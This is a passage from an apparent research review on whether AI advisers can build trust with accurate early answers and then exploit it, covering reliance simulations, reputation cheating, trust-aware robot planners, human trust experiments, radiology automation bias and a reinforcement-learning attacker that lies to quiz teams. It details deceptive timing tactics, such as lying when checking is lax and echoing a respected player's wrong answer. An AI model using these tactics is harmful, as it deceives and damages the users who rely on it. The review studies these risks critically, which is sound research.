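For the comparison of two-attack plans, the paper gives an attacked task an evaluation of 0.3 and a clean task 0.7. An attack on the first task then leaves reliance at

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70

which is exactly the threshold, so the user keeps deferring. Clean tasks with an evaluation of 0.7 hold reliance where it is. The attack on the last task therefore succeeds too, and the first-and-last plan scores 0.36. A third attack adds nothing, and the best score with three is 0.35. These values do reproduce an optimum of two attacks, but the explanation in the paper is that reliance partly recovers during the middle tasks, and here it neither drops below the threshold nor recovers.

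With a threshold of 0.701, the user would stop deferring after the first attack and never start again, because clean evaluations of 0.7 cannot lift reliance above 0.7. The first-and-last plan would fall from 0.36 to 0.19, and would go from being the best way to place two attacks to being tied for the worst.

Spacing out the attacks can still help an attacker. If an attacked task has an evaluation of 0 and a clean one 0.9, reliance falls to 0.64 after the first attack and is back above 0.7 by the fourth task. Attacking first and last scores 0.34. Whether this works on a real clerk depends on how quickly the clerk regains trust, which is an assumption in these simulations and not a measured value.

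The simulations also leave out most of what the central claim is about. The user starts with high trust, so an attacker doesn't need to build it. A user who defers to the AI never checks its output, so early accuracy can't make the user check less. All ten tasks count equally, so no error can be a high-impact failure.

### When one task matters more than the others

The missing stake can be added to the one-attack derivation by counting the last task ten times as much as each of the others and summing the losses instead of averaging them. This extension is not in the paper. With the more accurate human, an attack on the first task causes a total loss of 1 + 8 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2.8, and an attack on the last task causes a total loss of 9 × 0.2 + 10 × 1 = 11.8.

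| Error rates | No attack | Attack on first task | Attack on last task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human 0.1, model 0.2 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 11.8 |
| Human 0.2, model 0.1 | 1.9 | 4.6 | 10.9 |

Waiting is now worthwhile for the attacker whether the person or the model is the better judge. Most of the harm comes from a single bad decision on the large task, and the decisions on the nine small tasks hardly matter. When the model is the better judge, waiting becomes worthwhile once the last task counts a little over twice as much as each of the others, close to the factor of two that an enemy adviser needed in the two-round game.

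This assumes that the user defers on the large task as readily as on the small ones. Fan and colleagues' full framework includes a term that lowers reliance as a task's risk rises, but they set it to zero for the timing analysis. If the user always did the large task themselves, an attack on it would achieve nothing. With the better model, waiting is still the stronger plan if the user defers on the large task more than about one time in five.

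In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, a study of online marketplaces, Kerr and Cohen (2009) had already named this attack "value imbalance". A seller is honest on small sales and uses the resulting reputation to cheat on very large ones. They expected it to work against the Beta Reputation System because that system counts every sale equally, whatever its value. The system estimates a seller's honesty from counts of honest and dishonest sales, much as the Beta model estimates trust. Their simulated market had 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers followed the cheating strategy under test, and buyers did not learn that they had been cheated until 14 days after the sale. Kerr and Cohen report that several kinds of cheats could beat the systems they tested without knowing which one was in use.

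The clerk's trust has the same weakness if it is based on a count of payments. After two hundred payments of $500 and the discovery of one $10,000 theft, the Beta model still gives a trust of 0.98. If each payment counted in proportion to its size, the theft would count as 20 failures and trust would fall to 0.77, which would protect the firm against a second theft but not the first.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI agents come up with such strategies unprompted. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, played all the sellers and buyers, and the sellers answered questions about their plans before acting. When buyers' ratings were the only check on sellers, every seller planned to exploit the final round, but only 23 percent showed an intention to use value imbalance. That figure may be low partly because the market had only two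 price levels, which left little room to move from small sales to large ones. Because the buyers were also AI agents, the experiment provides evidence about attackers but not about human trust.

The final round tempts these sellers for the same reason it tempted the enemy in the two-round game, regardless of earlier trust. Human sellers seem to respond to it too. Lei and colleagues cite a study of eBay in which negative feedback rose by 44 percent before sellers left. The last of the ten tasks in the timing simulations has the same advantage, but an attacker who doesn't know which task is last can't count on it.

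### Robots that handle the bottles first

A late attack on a large task needs people who hand it over because the small ones went well. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested something close to this with a harmless robot. A robot arm clears three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for an object, the person can let it carry on or pick the object up instead. The team scores points as follows:

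| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues first used the choices and trust ratings of 222 people online to estimate how results change trust and how trust changes behaviour. In their model, a person who trusts the robot more gives it a higher chance of success. The probability that the person lets it carry on follows an S-shaped curve in the expected number of points. For example, if the person's estimate of the robot's chances rises from 0.5 to 0.9, that probability rises from 62 to 71 percent for a bottle and from 5 to 86 percent for the glass. Trust makes the most difference where there is most to lose, because people have little reason to stop a robot from picking up a plastic bottle.

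The robot can't observe a person's trust directly, so Chen and colleagues used a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard method for planning when part of the situation is hidden. The program estimates trust from whether the person steps in, predicts how each possible action would change it, and picks the sequence with the highest expected total reward. The resulting plan moved the bottles first and the glass last. A planner that ignored trust began with the glass, which was worth the most.

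They compared the two plans with 201 people online, who watched videos, and 20 people in the laboratory with a real robot. The plan that took account of trust earned significantly more points in both settings. With that plan, people stepped in on the glass 31 percent less often online and 71 percent less often in the laboratory. The robot never failed in these trials, so people benefited from letting it carry on. But someone who gained from broken glasses could use the same planner with different scoring, and would have the same reason to begin with the bottles.

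This is the best evidence here that trust earned when stakes are low still has an effect when they are high. People were more careful with the glass throughout, but they became less careful with it after watching the robot handle the bottles. However, participants could lose only points, and they received a flat payment. The evidence that trust caused the change is also weaker than the evidence for the change itself. Average trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two plans, which Chen and colleagues attribute partly to early successes having a larger effect than late ones. The model that included trust had at least three more parameters than one that left it out, but fitted people's choices only slightly better (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4, respectively).

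The same method can also lower trust. In another simulation, Chen and colleagues gave the robot a 90 percent chance of dropping the glass and allowed it to fail on purpose. The planner sent it to the can first, to see whether the person would step in. If the person didn't step in, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles, so that the person would take over when it reached for the glass. This plan averaged −1.36 points over 10,000 runs, against −1.65 for one that tried to keep trust as high as possible. Lowering trust helps the user here because the robot is bad with glasses. If the robot were competent, the same staged failures would be an attack that destroys the person's trust in it.

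A planner may mislead people even when they share its objective. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, consider people who infer a robot's objective from its actions, assuming those actions are the best ones for that objective. They find that a robot can exploit this assumption to reach its objective more efficiently. The effect was benign in their user study, where the robot's behaviour was more communicative and users were more involved.

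Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, ran a planner on the Beta model in a simulated search of several sites. At each site the robot advises whether to put on heavy protective gear, which takes extra time but prevents injury if there is a threat. The planner learned to give advice it rated as wrong when it assumed that people who distrust the robot do the opposite of what it recommends, but not when it assumed they follow their own judgement. Under the first assumption, a person with a trust of 0.2 does the opposite 80 percent of the time, so bad advice leads to the right action four times as often as good advice. Bad advice also keeps trust low, so the person keeps tending to do the opposite.

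As a remedy, Guo and colleagues give the robot a bonus for actions that gain trust. The bonus is largest at the start of the mission and shrinks over time, so the robot has a reason to be accurate early, while there is still time to benefit from the person's trust. Their evidence comes entirely from simulation. They also assume that distrustful people do the opposite of what they are advised, an idea taken from research on how people treat one another, which may not apply to how people treat robots.

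## Experiments without an attacker on early accuracy and later checking

Researchers have used experiments on people, mostly without an attacker, to study two questions that simulations can't settle: how quickly a clerk regains trust after a theft, and whether a good start makes the clerk careless. They decide in advance which of a system's answers will be wrong, then measure how participants' trust, decisions or detection of errors change. Such experiments can test each step of the central claim separately: early accuracy raises reliance, reliance lowers checking, and less checking lets harmful errors through.

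The rules behind the simulations imply different effects of early accuracy. If people count successes and failures, as in the Beta model, the order of results doesn't matter. If older results fade, as under the smoothing rule, recent results matter most. People might also judge later results by their first impression, in which case early results matter most. The central claim doesn't require strong first impressions, since a user who only counts will also have high trust after nine good results. But it matters to an attacker whether a good start still helps once the user has seen an error.

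### The same record in a different order

One way to separate these predictions is to show two groups the same answers in opposite orders. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) did this with a simulated image classifier that named the insects and other arthropods in 40 photographs, getting 19 right and 21 wrong. Some participants saw all the right labels first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first. Of the 111 people in the analysis, about half had at least a year of university coursework in entomology, and the rest knew little or nothing about it. Everyone rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five photographs and estimated the classifier's accuracy at the end.

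The order of right and wrong labels made no significant difference to the novices, who trusted the classifier throughout and overestimated its accuracy. They had to spot the errors themselves and probably missed most of them. Among the experienced participants, those who saw right labels first started with high trust and lowered it as errors appeared. Those who saw wrong labels first started with low trust and mostly kept it low, even though every later label was right. One of them noticed the improvement but had found the early mistakes "too scandalous".

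Averaged over the session, experienced participants' trust was much higher when the correct labels came first. However, this average is a poor test of whether early labels count for more. Someone who weighed all labels equally, so that their trust was the share of correct labels so far, would give eight ratings averaging about 80 percent with the correct labels first and about 17 percent with the wrong ones first, even though their final rating would be 47.5 percent in either order.

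The final judgements are more informative, because by then everyone had seen the same 40 labels. Experienced participants who had seen the correct labels first gave significantly higher estimates of the classifier's accuracy, so early labels influenced their estimates more than later ones. On a final trust questionnaire, the effect of order was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

These participants still noticed later errors after a good first impression. Of the 28 experienced participants who saw the right labels first, 21 said their trust started high and then fell. However, an attacker might need only one wrong label, and these participants saw 21 in a row.

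Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, tested the effect of the order in which an assistant gave right and wrong suggestions over several days. Their 201 participants completed three sessions, two days apart, with two housing searches in each. Only one of the twelve homes on the site met all the requirements, and finding it earned a bonus of £0.25. Participants could ask the assistant for a suggestion and open the listing to check it. The suggestions within a session were either all right or all wrong, so there were eight possible sequences over the three sessions.

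When only one session was accurate, average trust was higher if that session came first than if it came last. When two were accurate, their order made no significant difference. People who got wrong suggestions in the first session and right ones in the next two trusted the assistant more after each session.

This pattern doesn't fit any of the predictions well. Averaging the ratings again gives early accuracy more weight, since an accurate first session affects all three ratings and an accurate last session affects only one. Someone who weighed the sessions equally would average 61 percent if only the first was accurate and 11 percent if only the last was. The difference between those groups therefore shows that earlier sessions have some lasting effect, but not that the first has a special one. Equal weighting also predicts a large gap between people whose two accurate sessions came first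 (89 percent) and those whose came last (39 percent), but Tolmeijer and colleagues found no significant gap. They suggest that people may forgive an early fault if the system seems to be improving. With about 25 people per group, the study could also have missed a small difference.

*Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023) provides the best evidence that recent events matter. In the study, 245 people judged from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. An AI model advised them on each of 20 profiles and was right on 15, and they learned after each decision whether they had been correct. The researchers fitted a hidden Markov model with three levels of trust, and its predictions became clearly worse when they removed the result of the previous task. In the fitted model, a person with high trust who had just accepted advice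 was about 15 percentage points more likely to stay at that level if the advice had been right than if it had been wrong.

The model represents the past only through the current level of trust and the latest result, so it can't show whether the first few tasks have an effect of their own. Li and colleagues also varied the stake. Every participant earned 10 points for a correct decision, but some lost 5 points for a wrong one and others lost 20. With the larger penalty, the chance of trust staying at the same level was 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points higher. But each participant faced the same penalty throughout, so nobody moved from small decisions to large ones as the clerk does.

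An attacker would probably learn little from knowing a victim's personality. Tolmeijer and colleagues found no significant effect of people's general propensity to trust, and only small effects of age and affinity for technology. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which such traits did not predict reliance on AI advice. It proposes that the trust a person reports after one problem better predicts whether they will accept advice on the next, including wrong advice. If so, people would be more vulnerable to an operator with full logs, who can watch their trust rise and fall.

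### How long lost trust stays lost

After the AI makes an error, the attacker's chance of success depends on how fast the user's trust returns. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues measured this question by question in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023). Participants each saw 60 questions with a simulated AI's answers and stated confidence. For each one, they judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement and then learned the result. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

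For the control group, the AI's stated confidence was a good guide throughout. Anyone who accepted every answer with a stated confidence above 45 percent would have been right about 91 percent of the time. Another group saw ten questions of this kind, then five on which the AI was wrong but stated a confidence of 70 to 100 percent, then 45 more like the first ten. This group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the control group.

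Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confidently wrong answers. The table shows the results after those answers, separately for the periods up to and after question 40.

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet, up to 40 | Average bet, after 40 | Correct judgements, up to 40 | Correct judgements, after 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
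| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

After five errors, people eventually judged the answers almost as well as the control group did, but they kept betting less. Under the smoothing rule with α at 0.8, the errors would have lost more than 99 percent of their weight after 25 ordinary questions, so bets should have returned to normal.

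Dhuliawala and colleagues estimate that a single error lowered bets by half a cent, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). If the clerk reacted this weakly to one discovered theft, the self-limiting loop would barely start, and the fraudster could try again soon. But one error in this experiment cost at most 10 cents, and a clerk who has just lost the firm $10,000 would presumably react more strongly.

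The bets are also an imperfect measure of reliance. Someone who sees 30 percent confidence, judges the answer wrong and bets 10 cents on that judgement is rejecting the answer but fully trusting the confidence score. So the lasting damage was to people's trust in the AI's reported confidence. Correct answers given with too little confidence also did damage. Participants who saw five of them later earned 4.2 cents per question, compared with 5.2 in the control group and 4.0 after five confidently wrong answers.

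Distrust spread from one kind of question to another. When the AI made confident errors only on mathematics or only on trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected kind and by 0.53 cents on the other. The invoice fraudster needs trust to spread similarly, so that a good record on small payments makes the clerk less careful with a large one, but this experiment tested only distrust.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports that participants also used a generative AI tool less after they had seen more errors. Whether the errors fell on easy or hard tasks affected how well people expected the tool to perform but had no significant effect on how much they used it. This is another case where a questionnaire about trust would have been a poor guide to behaviour. An exploratory analysis did find an effect of difficulty among participants who rarely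 consume content about AI.

### Why the order experiments disagree

The experiments differ in how participants found out about errors and in how long they used the system.

| Participants | How they learned of errors | Exposure | Closest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices in Nourani and colleagues | Had to spot them | 40 photographs, about 20 minutes | Order does not matter |
| Experienced people in Nourani and colleagues | Had to spot them | 40 photographs, about 20 minutes | Early events matter most |
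| Tolmeijer and colleagues | Could check each suggestion | Six searches over five days | None |
| Dhuliawala and colleagues | Saw the result after each bet | 60 questions, about 7 minutes | None, as a cluster of errors had a lasting effect |
| Li and colleagues | Saw the result after each decision | 20 decisions | Recent events matter most |

The experts' knowledge of entomology best explains why their results differed from the novices'. Both groups saw the same labels without being given the answers, but only the experts knew enough to recognise many of the mistakes. Order made no difference to the novices because they didn't notice that the classifier had got better or worse, so their result is poor evidence that people count successes and failures evenly. Similarly, a clerk who learns about thefts only at the annual audit can't recognise a system's mistakes before then.

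Feedback after every task makes the latest result hard to ignore, which may be why that result mattered so much in the income experiment. This can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the betting experiment got the same kind of feedback and still reacted to old errors. Those errors came five in a row, all with high stated confidence, and looked like a breakdown. In the income experiment, five errors fell among 20 randomly chosen profiles, so participants had less reason to think anything had changed.

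The time between interactions may also matter. Bets did not recover within a sitting of about seven minutes, whereas trust in the housing assistant recovered over sessions two days apart. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps might dampen strong feelings of trust or mistrust. The housing participants also saw two full sessions of good suggestions, which gave them more chance to change their minds. The experiments measured trust in different ways too, so it's hard to say whether the gaps or the good suggestions made the difference. None of the experiments lasted as long as a clerk would need to approve two hundred payments.

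### Steady automation and missed failures

High reliance doesn't help an attacker if the user still checks everything. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment from aviation psychology on whether people stop checking. Forty people used a flight simulator on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability, defined as the percentage of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at a high or low level for some participants and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

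After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied.

The experiment's main comparison is between automation with steady reliability and automation with changing reliability, and the steady condition included a routine whose reliability was always low. So predictability may lower vigilance whether or not the automation is accurate, although the result is often taken as evidence that good automation makes people careless. The clerk's assistant is both accurate and predictable, so the experiment gives reason to worry about the clerk under either reading. An assistant that made an occasional obvious mistake might keep the clerk more alert, which is also an argument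 for training that exposes users to failures.

Missed failures are also only indirect evidence about checking, because a participant who misses one may have looked at the display without taking in what it showed. A direct measure would record the check itself, such as a glance at a gauge, a click on a housing listing or the opening of a supplier file. Few studies measure both trust and checking in this way, so the step from reliance to less checking remains the least well tested part of the central claim.

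Checking less isn't necessarily a mistake, either. If opening the supplier file costs $5 of the clerk's time and one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, it is worth checking a $10,000 payment but not a $500 one. A clerk who stops checking small payments makes a mistake only if the habit carries over to large ones. The flight simulator experiment had only one monitoring task, so it could not show whether people keep such habits when the stakes rise.

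### When wrong advice gets accepted

Researchers have studied the third step, from less checking to accepted errors, most closely in radiology. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, says the clearest experimental estimate of this bias comes from a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. In that study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating from a simulated system that the radiologists believed was a newly developed AI product.

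The system's first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3 and 24.8 percent for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3 and 45.5 percent for very experienced readers.

It is unclear from this experiment whether the ten correct suggestions made radiologists more likely to accept the serious errors that followed, because every radiologist saw them and no comparison group went straight to the other 40 mammograms. Radiologists might have followed a supposed AI product just as readily from the first image. The figures also compare correct suggestions with wrong ones, so part of the gap may reflect help from the correct ones.

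Because the researchers controlled the suggestions, the result shows how radiologists in 2023 responded to advice they attributed to AI, but reveals little about the tools themselves. A current tool might be wrong much less than 30 percent of the time. Radiologists would then have fewer errors to accept, but also fewer chances to learn to doubt the tool.

In a newer study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in artery walls) in 20 brain scans, once with AI marks and once without. The table shows how often they rated a scan as unremarkable when the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

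| Readers | Without AI | With a false AI mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |

False marks therefore greatly changed the judgement of inexperienced readers but left the share for very experienced readers unchanged. Experience seems to have protected readers better here than with mammograms, though each group had only three people. The kind of error may also matter, because a mark on a scan shows the reader exactly what to check, while a wrong rating for a whole mammogram doesn't.

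Automation bias is hard to measure in research with language models. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, classifies a response as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. This is stricter than counting every wrong answer, but it still includes mistakes the residents would have made without the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that the fluent, assured language of generative models makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly.

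Unlike the mammography study, the housing experiment allows a comparison between participants who received wrong suggestions after accurate sessions and those who received them after inaccurate ones. Tolmeijer and colleagues don't make this comparison, but we can reconstruct approximate counts from the rates they publish. "Seen" means a participant asked for a suggestion and got a wrong one, and "submitted" means they then gave it as their answer.

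| Session | Earlier sessions | Wrong suggestions seen | Submitted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 116 | 12 | 10% |
| Second | Inaccurate | 52 | 4 | 8% |
| Second | Accurate | 75 | 27 | 36% |
| Third | Both inaccurate | 15 | 2 | 13% |
| Third | One accurate | 62 | 6 | 10% |
| Third | Both accurate | 37 | 4 | 11% |

The results of the second session fit the central claim. People who had received good suggestions two days earlier submitted wrong suggestions more than four times as often as people who had received bad ones. The gap is probably too large to be chance, even though each person could appear twice in the counts. The result covers every step from early accuracy to an accepted error, on a task where participants could have caught the error by reading the listing.

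The effect disappeared in the third session. After two accurate sessions, people submitted only 11 percent of the wrong suggestions they saw, about the same as everyone else, although the additional accurate session should have made them still more willing to accept one. The site had the same twelve homes throughout, so by the third session participants may have known them well enough to recognise a bad match at once. If so, their growing familiarity with the homes outweighed the carelessness that came from using an accurate assistant. A clerk who knows the suppliers well might similarly spot a fake company, but would be unlikely to spot one wrong digit in an account number.

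### Errors that nobody timed

In all these experiments, the errors followed a plan that did not depend on what the participant was doing. An attacker who watches the user can get more errors past them by choosing when to place each one. Suppose a clerk checks nine payments in ten in normal weeks but only one in ten during the rush at the end of the quarter, when an eighth of all payments arrive. Over the whole quarter the clerk checks 80 percent of payments, so a false account number placed at random escapes checking 20 percent of the time. One placed during the rush escapes 90 percent of the time. An experiment with randomly placed errors would measure only the 20 percent rate. An operator with a log of every approval could get close to 90 percent, while the invoice fraudster, who can only guess when the clerk is busy, would fall somewhere in between.

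The experiments may also understate the danger because their systems were often wrong. The income model made errors on a quarter of the profiles, the mammography system on 30 percent of the later images and the insect classifier on more than half. Participants who noticed had good reason to become wary, but the clerk has seen two hundred correct payments and no errors. On the other hand, participants in most of these studies risked a few cents or a small bonus, and people with more to lose may check more.

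No experiment here has a system work for a long time without errors and then make a single error just as the stakes suddenly rise. The table-clearing robot went from handling bottles to handling a wine glass but never dropped anything. The mammography system made many errors, but the stakes of its users' decisions never rose.

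## Experiments in which an AI adviser turns against its users

A few experiments have tested people against a program that chooses when to mislead them. In the one closest to the clerk's situation, Musaffar and colleagues gave quiz teams an AI adviser that helped them for ten rounds and then lied whenever a planning program calculated that lying would be advantageous. In an earlier study, researchers trained programs to steer people's choices in simple games, one of which involved trusting a partner with money. Both kinds of attack worked, but it is much harder to tell whether gaining people's trust first made them more effective.

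### A quiz team with a dishonest member

The quiz had 75 players in 25 teams of three, and each team answered 25 multiple-choice questions. In every round the players first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and talked it over by text. The AI couldn't join the conversation. Each player then divided 100 points among themselves, their two teammates and the AI. Points placed on anyone who was right counted towards the team's score. The game then revealed the right answer, so everyone knew who had been wrong.

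The points measure reliance directly, since a player who puts 40 of them on the AI has staked two fifths of the round's points on its answer. In a sample record from the preprint, a player had answered Berkshire in round four and the AI had answered Hertfordshire. The AI had been right in all three earlier rounds. The player admitted having no idea and switched to Hertfordshire "only because AI" had picked it.

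In the first ten rounds, the AI was right 75 percent of the time and the players about 42 percent, so it made sense for a player without a strong opinion to rely on the AI. In the last fifteen rounds, the players were right about 45 percent of the time. Both player figures are averages calculated from the preprint's accuracy figures for each difficulty level.

In round eleven, an attacking program took over the AI's answers. Before each answer, it received every team member's record of right and wrong answers, then chose whether to give the right answer or a wrong one. A model of trust predicted how the players would divide their points after each choice. The program's reward was the total damage to the team's score over the rounds ahead, so it had to weigh the harm of a wrong answer now against the influence it would lose later. This is model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program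 plans its actions by testing them on a model of the world, here a model of the players.

When the program lied, it chose the same answer as the most accurate of the players who were wrong in that round. A respected player therefore already supported the false answer, and when the truth came out, the AI looked no worse than a good player. To follow this rule, the program had to know the right answer and see everyone's choice before making its own. A dishonest operator might come close to having that information, but the invoice fraudster could not.

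Two versions of the attacker used different models of trust. One was a psychological model derived from the Beta model, which counts successes and failures. The other was a small neural network that Musaffar and colleagues had trained on earlier games to predict the division of points using the last five rounds.

### Why the program lied so often

The attacking program lied in 260 of the 375 rounds in which it was free to lie, or 69 percent, according to *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026), a later study of whether language models can spot the attack. It lied more often towards the end, when it had less future influence to lose.

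An invented example shows why a program with this reward would start lying early and lie often. Suppose two rounds remain and the program will certainly lie in the last one. The team gives the program 40 of every 100 points, a lie cuts that to 20 in the next round, and the players are right 43 percent of the time.

If the AI tells the truth in the first round, the team collects 40 points from its answer. In the last round the AI lies, so the 40 points on it bring in nothing and the 60 points on players bring in 60 × 0.43 = 25.8, for a total of 65.8. If the AI lies in the first round, the team collects nothing from it in either round, but has 80 points on players in the last round, which bring in 80 × 0.43 = 34.4. Both totals leave out the players' points from the first round, which are the same either way.

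This attacker loses little when players stop trusting it, because the points move to players who are usually wrong as well. Waiting would help it only if the last round counted nearly five times as much as the one before it, and the quiz had no such round. Harder questions were worth more, according to an online summary of the conference version by Musaffar and colleagues, but the players chose the difficulty themselves, and the stakes did not rise as the game went on. The program might well have lied from the first question if the researchers had let it, in which case the attack began with ten honest rounds only because the researchers thought it should.

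### What the lies cost

Scores fell under both attackers, but the evidence is good for only one of them. The percentages below come from the same online summary, and the significance tests come from the preprint.

| Attacker's model of trust | Teams | Fall in score | Compared with honest rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 12 | 15% | p = 0.12 |
| Data-driven | 13 | 24% | p < 0.01 |

The data-driven attacker also did significantly more harm than the psychological one (p < 0.05). With only 12 teams, a real fall of 15 percent could easily fail to reach significance, so the first row is weak evidence of harm but gives no reason to think the attacker is safe. According to the abstract, however, both attackers "can effectively harm" a team.

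Musaffar and colleagues released the study as a preprint in March 2025, presented it at a workshop that year, and published it in 2026 at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The subtitle changed from "Reinforcement Learning Attacks Damage Human-AI Teams and Teams of LLMs" to the more modest "Adversarial Attacks on Human-AI Teams and LLMs". In the conference abstract, they still call the data-driven model the best predictor of how players rate their teammates, but add that the psychological model "does not lag too far behind" in prediction. The p-value given for the damage in the summary is still 0.12.

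The summary also gives a simpler formula for the psychological model, in which each success raises trust by less than the one before and every failure lowers it by a fixed amount. Unlike in the original Beta model, a long good record doesn't reduce the trust lost after a failure. An attacker using this formula would predict little benefit from behaving well for a hundred rounds instead of ten.

Teams moved their points away from the AI once it began to lie, but they did not learn to trust their best player more or their worst player less. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that when the AI sided with the best player on a wrong answer, it may have reduced the team's trust in that player as well as in itself. They also suggest that people may be slow to revise their opinions of one another, or that the players may have been too similar to tell apart.

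The data-driven attacker did more damage than the other attacker but also lost more trust. Points on its answers fell more steeply (p < 0.001 for the decline). Since it didn't stay trusted for longer, it seems to have done more damage while it was trusted, though the preprint doesn't break the damage down in a way that would settle this.

Musaffar and colleagues conclude that people learn to distrust a bad AI "too late, only after significant harm". This was almost unavoidable in their quiz, because the only sign of a lie was a wrong answer, and players had already lost points by the time they saw it was wrong. The more important question is how many lies it takes before players distrust the AI. Musaffar and colleagues expect worse damage where feedback is slower than in the quiz. They also point out that their attacker needs accurate information about who was right, so slow feedback would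 make its planning harder too.

Players varied how much they trusted the AI. They quickly marked it down for missing an easy question, and gave it fewer points on easy questions than on hard ones. This was sensible, because people need less help with easy questions, but it meant they relied on the AI most where they were least able to catch a lie and, if the summary is right about the scoring, where a lie did the most damage.

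### Language models in the players' seats

The attacker planned from the record of right and wrong answers and ignored how the player divided the points, so the researchers could replay the same games with other players. They gave the records and chat logs to four language models from 2024 and early 2025 and had each divide the points as a player would. The models did not see the questions.

All four models scored significantly worse in the attacked rounds (p < 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini, p < 0.01 for o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1). Over the whole game, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better than the human teams, and the other three did slightly worse. The chat logs noticeably helped GPT-4o-mini, but the full history of results helped it hardly more than the last three rounds alone.

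Unlike the people, the models were warned in their instructions that a teammate might be giving wrong answers on purpose, and were told to give such a teammate no points. But the warning described a teammate who is "consistently" wrong, and this attacker still told the truth nearly a third of the time.

Performance fell most in o3-mini and R1, which reason at length before answering. Musaffar and colleagues suspect that a small early error grows as the models reason, but they also note that these two had more room to decline because they did best in the honest rounds. The second explanation doesn't depend on how the models reason, since anyone who makes good use of an adviser loses more when the advice turns bad.

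A lower score under attack reflects both the loss of a good adviser and the effect of deception, and the replays can't separate the two. Even someone who always knew whom to believe would lose points. Suppose each player is right 43 percent of the time and their errors are independent. All three are then wrong in about 19 percent of rounds. If an honest AI gives the right answer in three quarters of those rounds, someone who always knew whom to believe could score about 95 out of 100. If the AI instead lies whenever all three players are wrong, the same person could score at most about 81, a fall of 15 percent without any misplaced trust.

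### What the ten honest rounds contributed

The quiz shows that a build-then-exploit attack can succeed against people, but it can't show that building trust first helped. Every team had the same ten honest rounds, so there is no comparison team whose AI lied from the start or after three rounds.

A rough calculation suggests that the honest rounds may not have mattered much, because the damage was about as large as one would expect if nobody had ever trusted the AI more than anyone else. A team that learns nothing and always gives each member an equal 25 points would score (75 + 3 × 43) / 4 = 51 out of 100 with an honest AI. With an AI that lies in 69 percent of rounds and is right in the rest, it would score (31 + 3 × 43) / 4 = 40. That is a fall of 22 percent, compared with falls of 15 and 24 percent in the experiment. The calculation leaves out the extra value of hard questions, and real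 teams did move their points around.

Another hint comes from the models of trust. Musaffar and colleagues varied how many past rounds each model could see, from none to all 24, and the quality of the predictions hardly changed. They attribute this to a bias towards recent events. If the honest rounds had a lasting effect on the players, a model with access to those rounds should have made better predictions late in the game. However, all the teams had seen an equally accurate AI in those rounds, so there was too little variation for a model to learn what effect that accuracy had.

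The baseline is also imperfect because it projects the expected score for the last fifteen rounds from the first ten, so anything else that changed during the game would count as damage. Players might have tired or picked harder questions. The preprint's table of difficulty and accuracy, which covers 375 rounds (the equivalent of 15 full games), partly addresses this concern. Hard questions made up 47 percent of the early rounds and 49 percent of the later ones, and accuracy rose slightly. Neither change would explain a fall of 24 percent. If anything, the projection may be too low, since teams with an honest AI might have improved as they learned how good it was.

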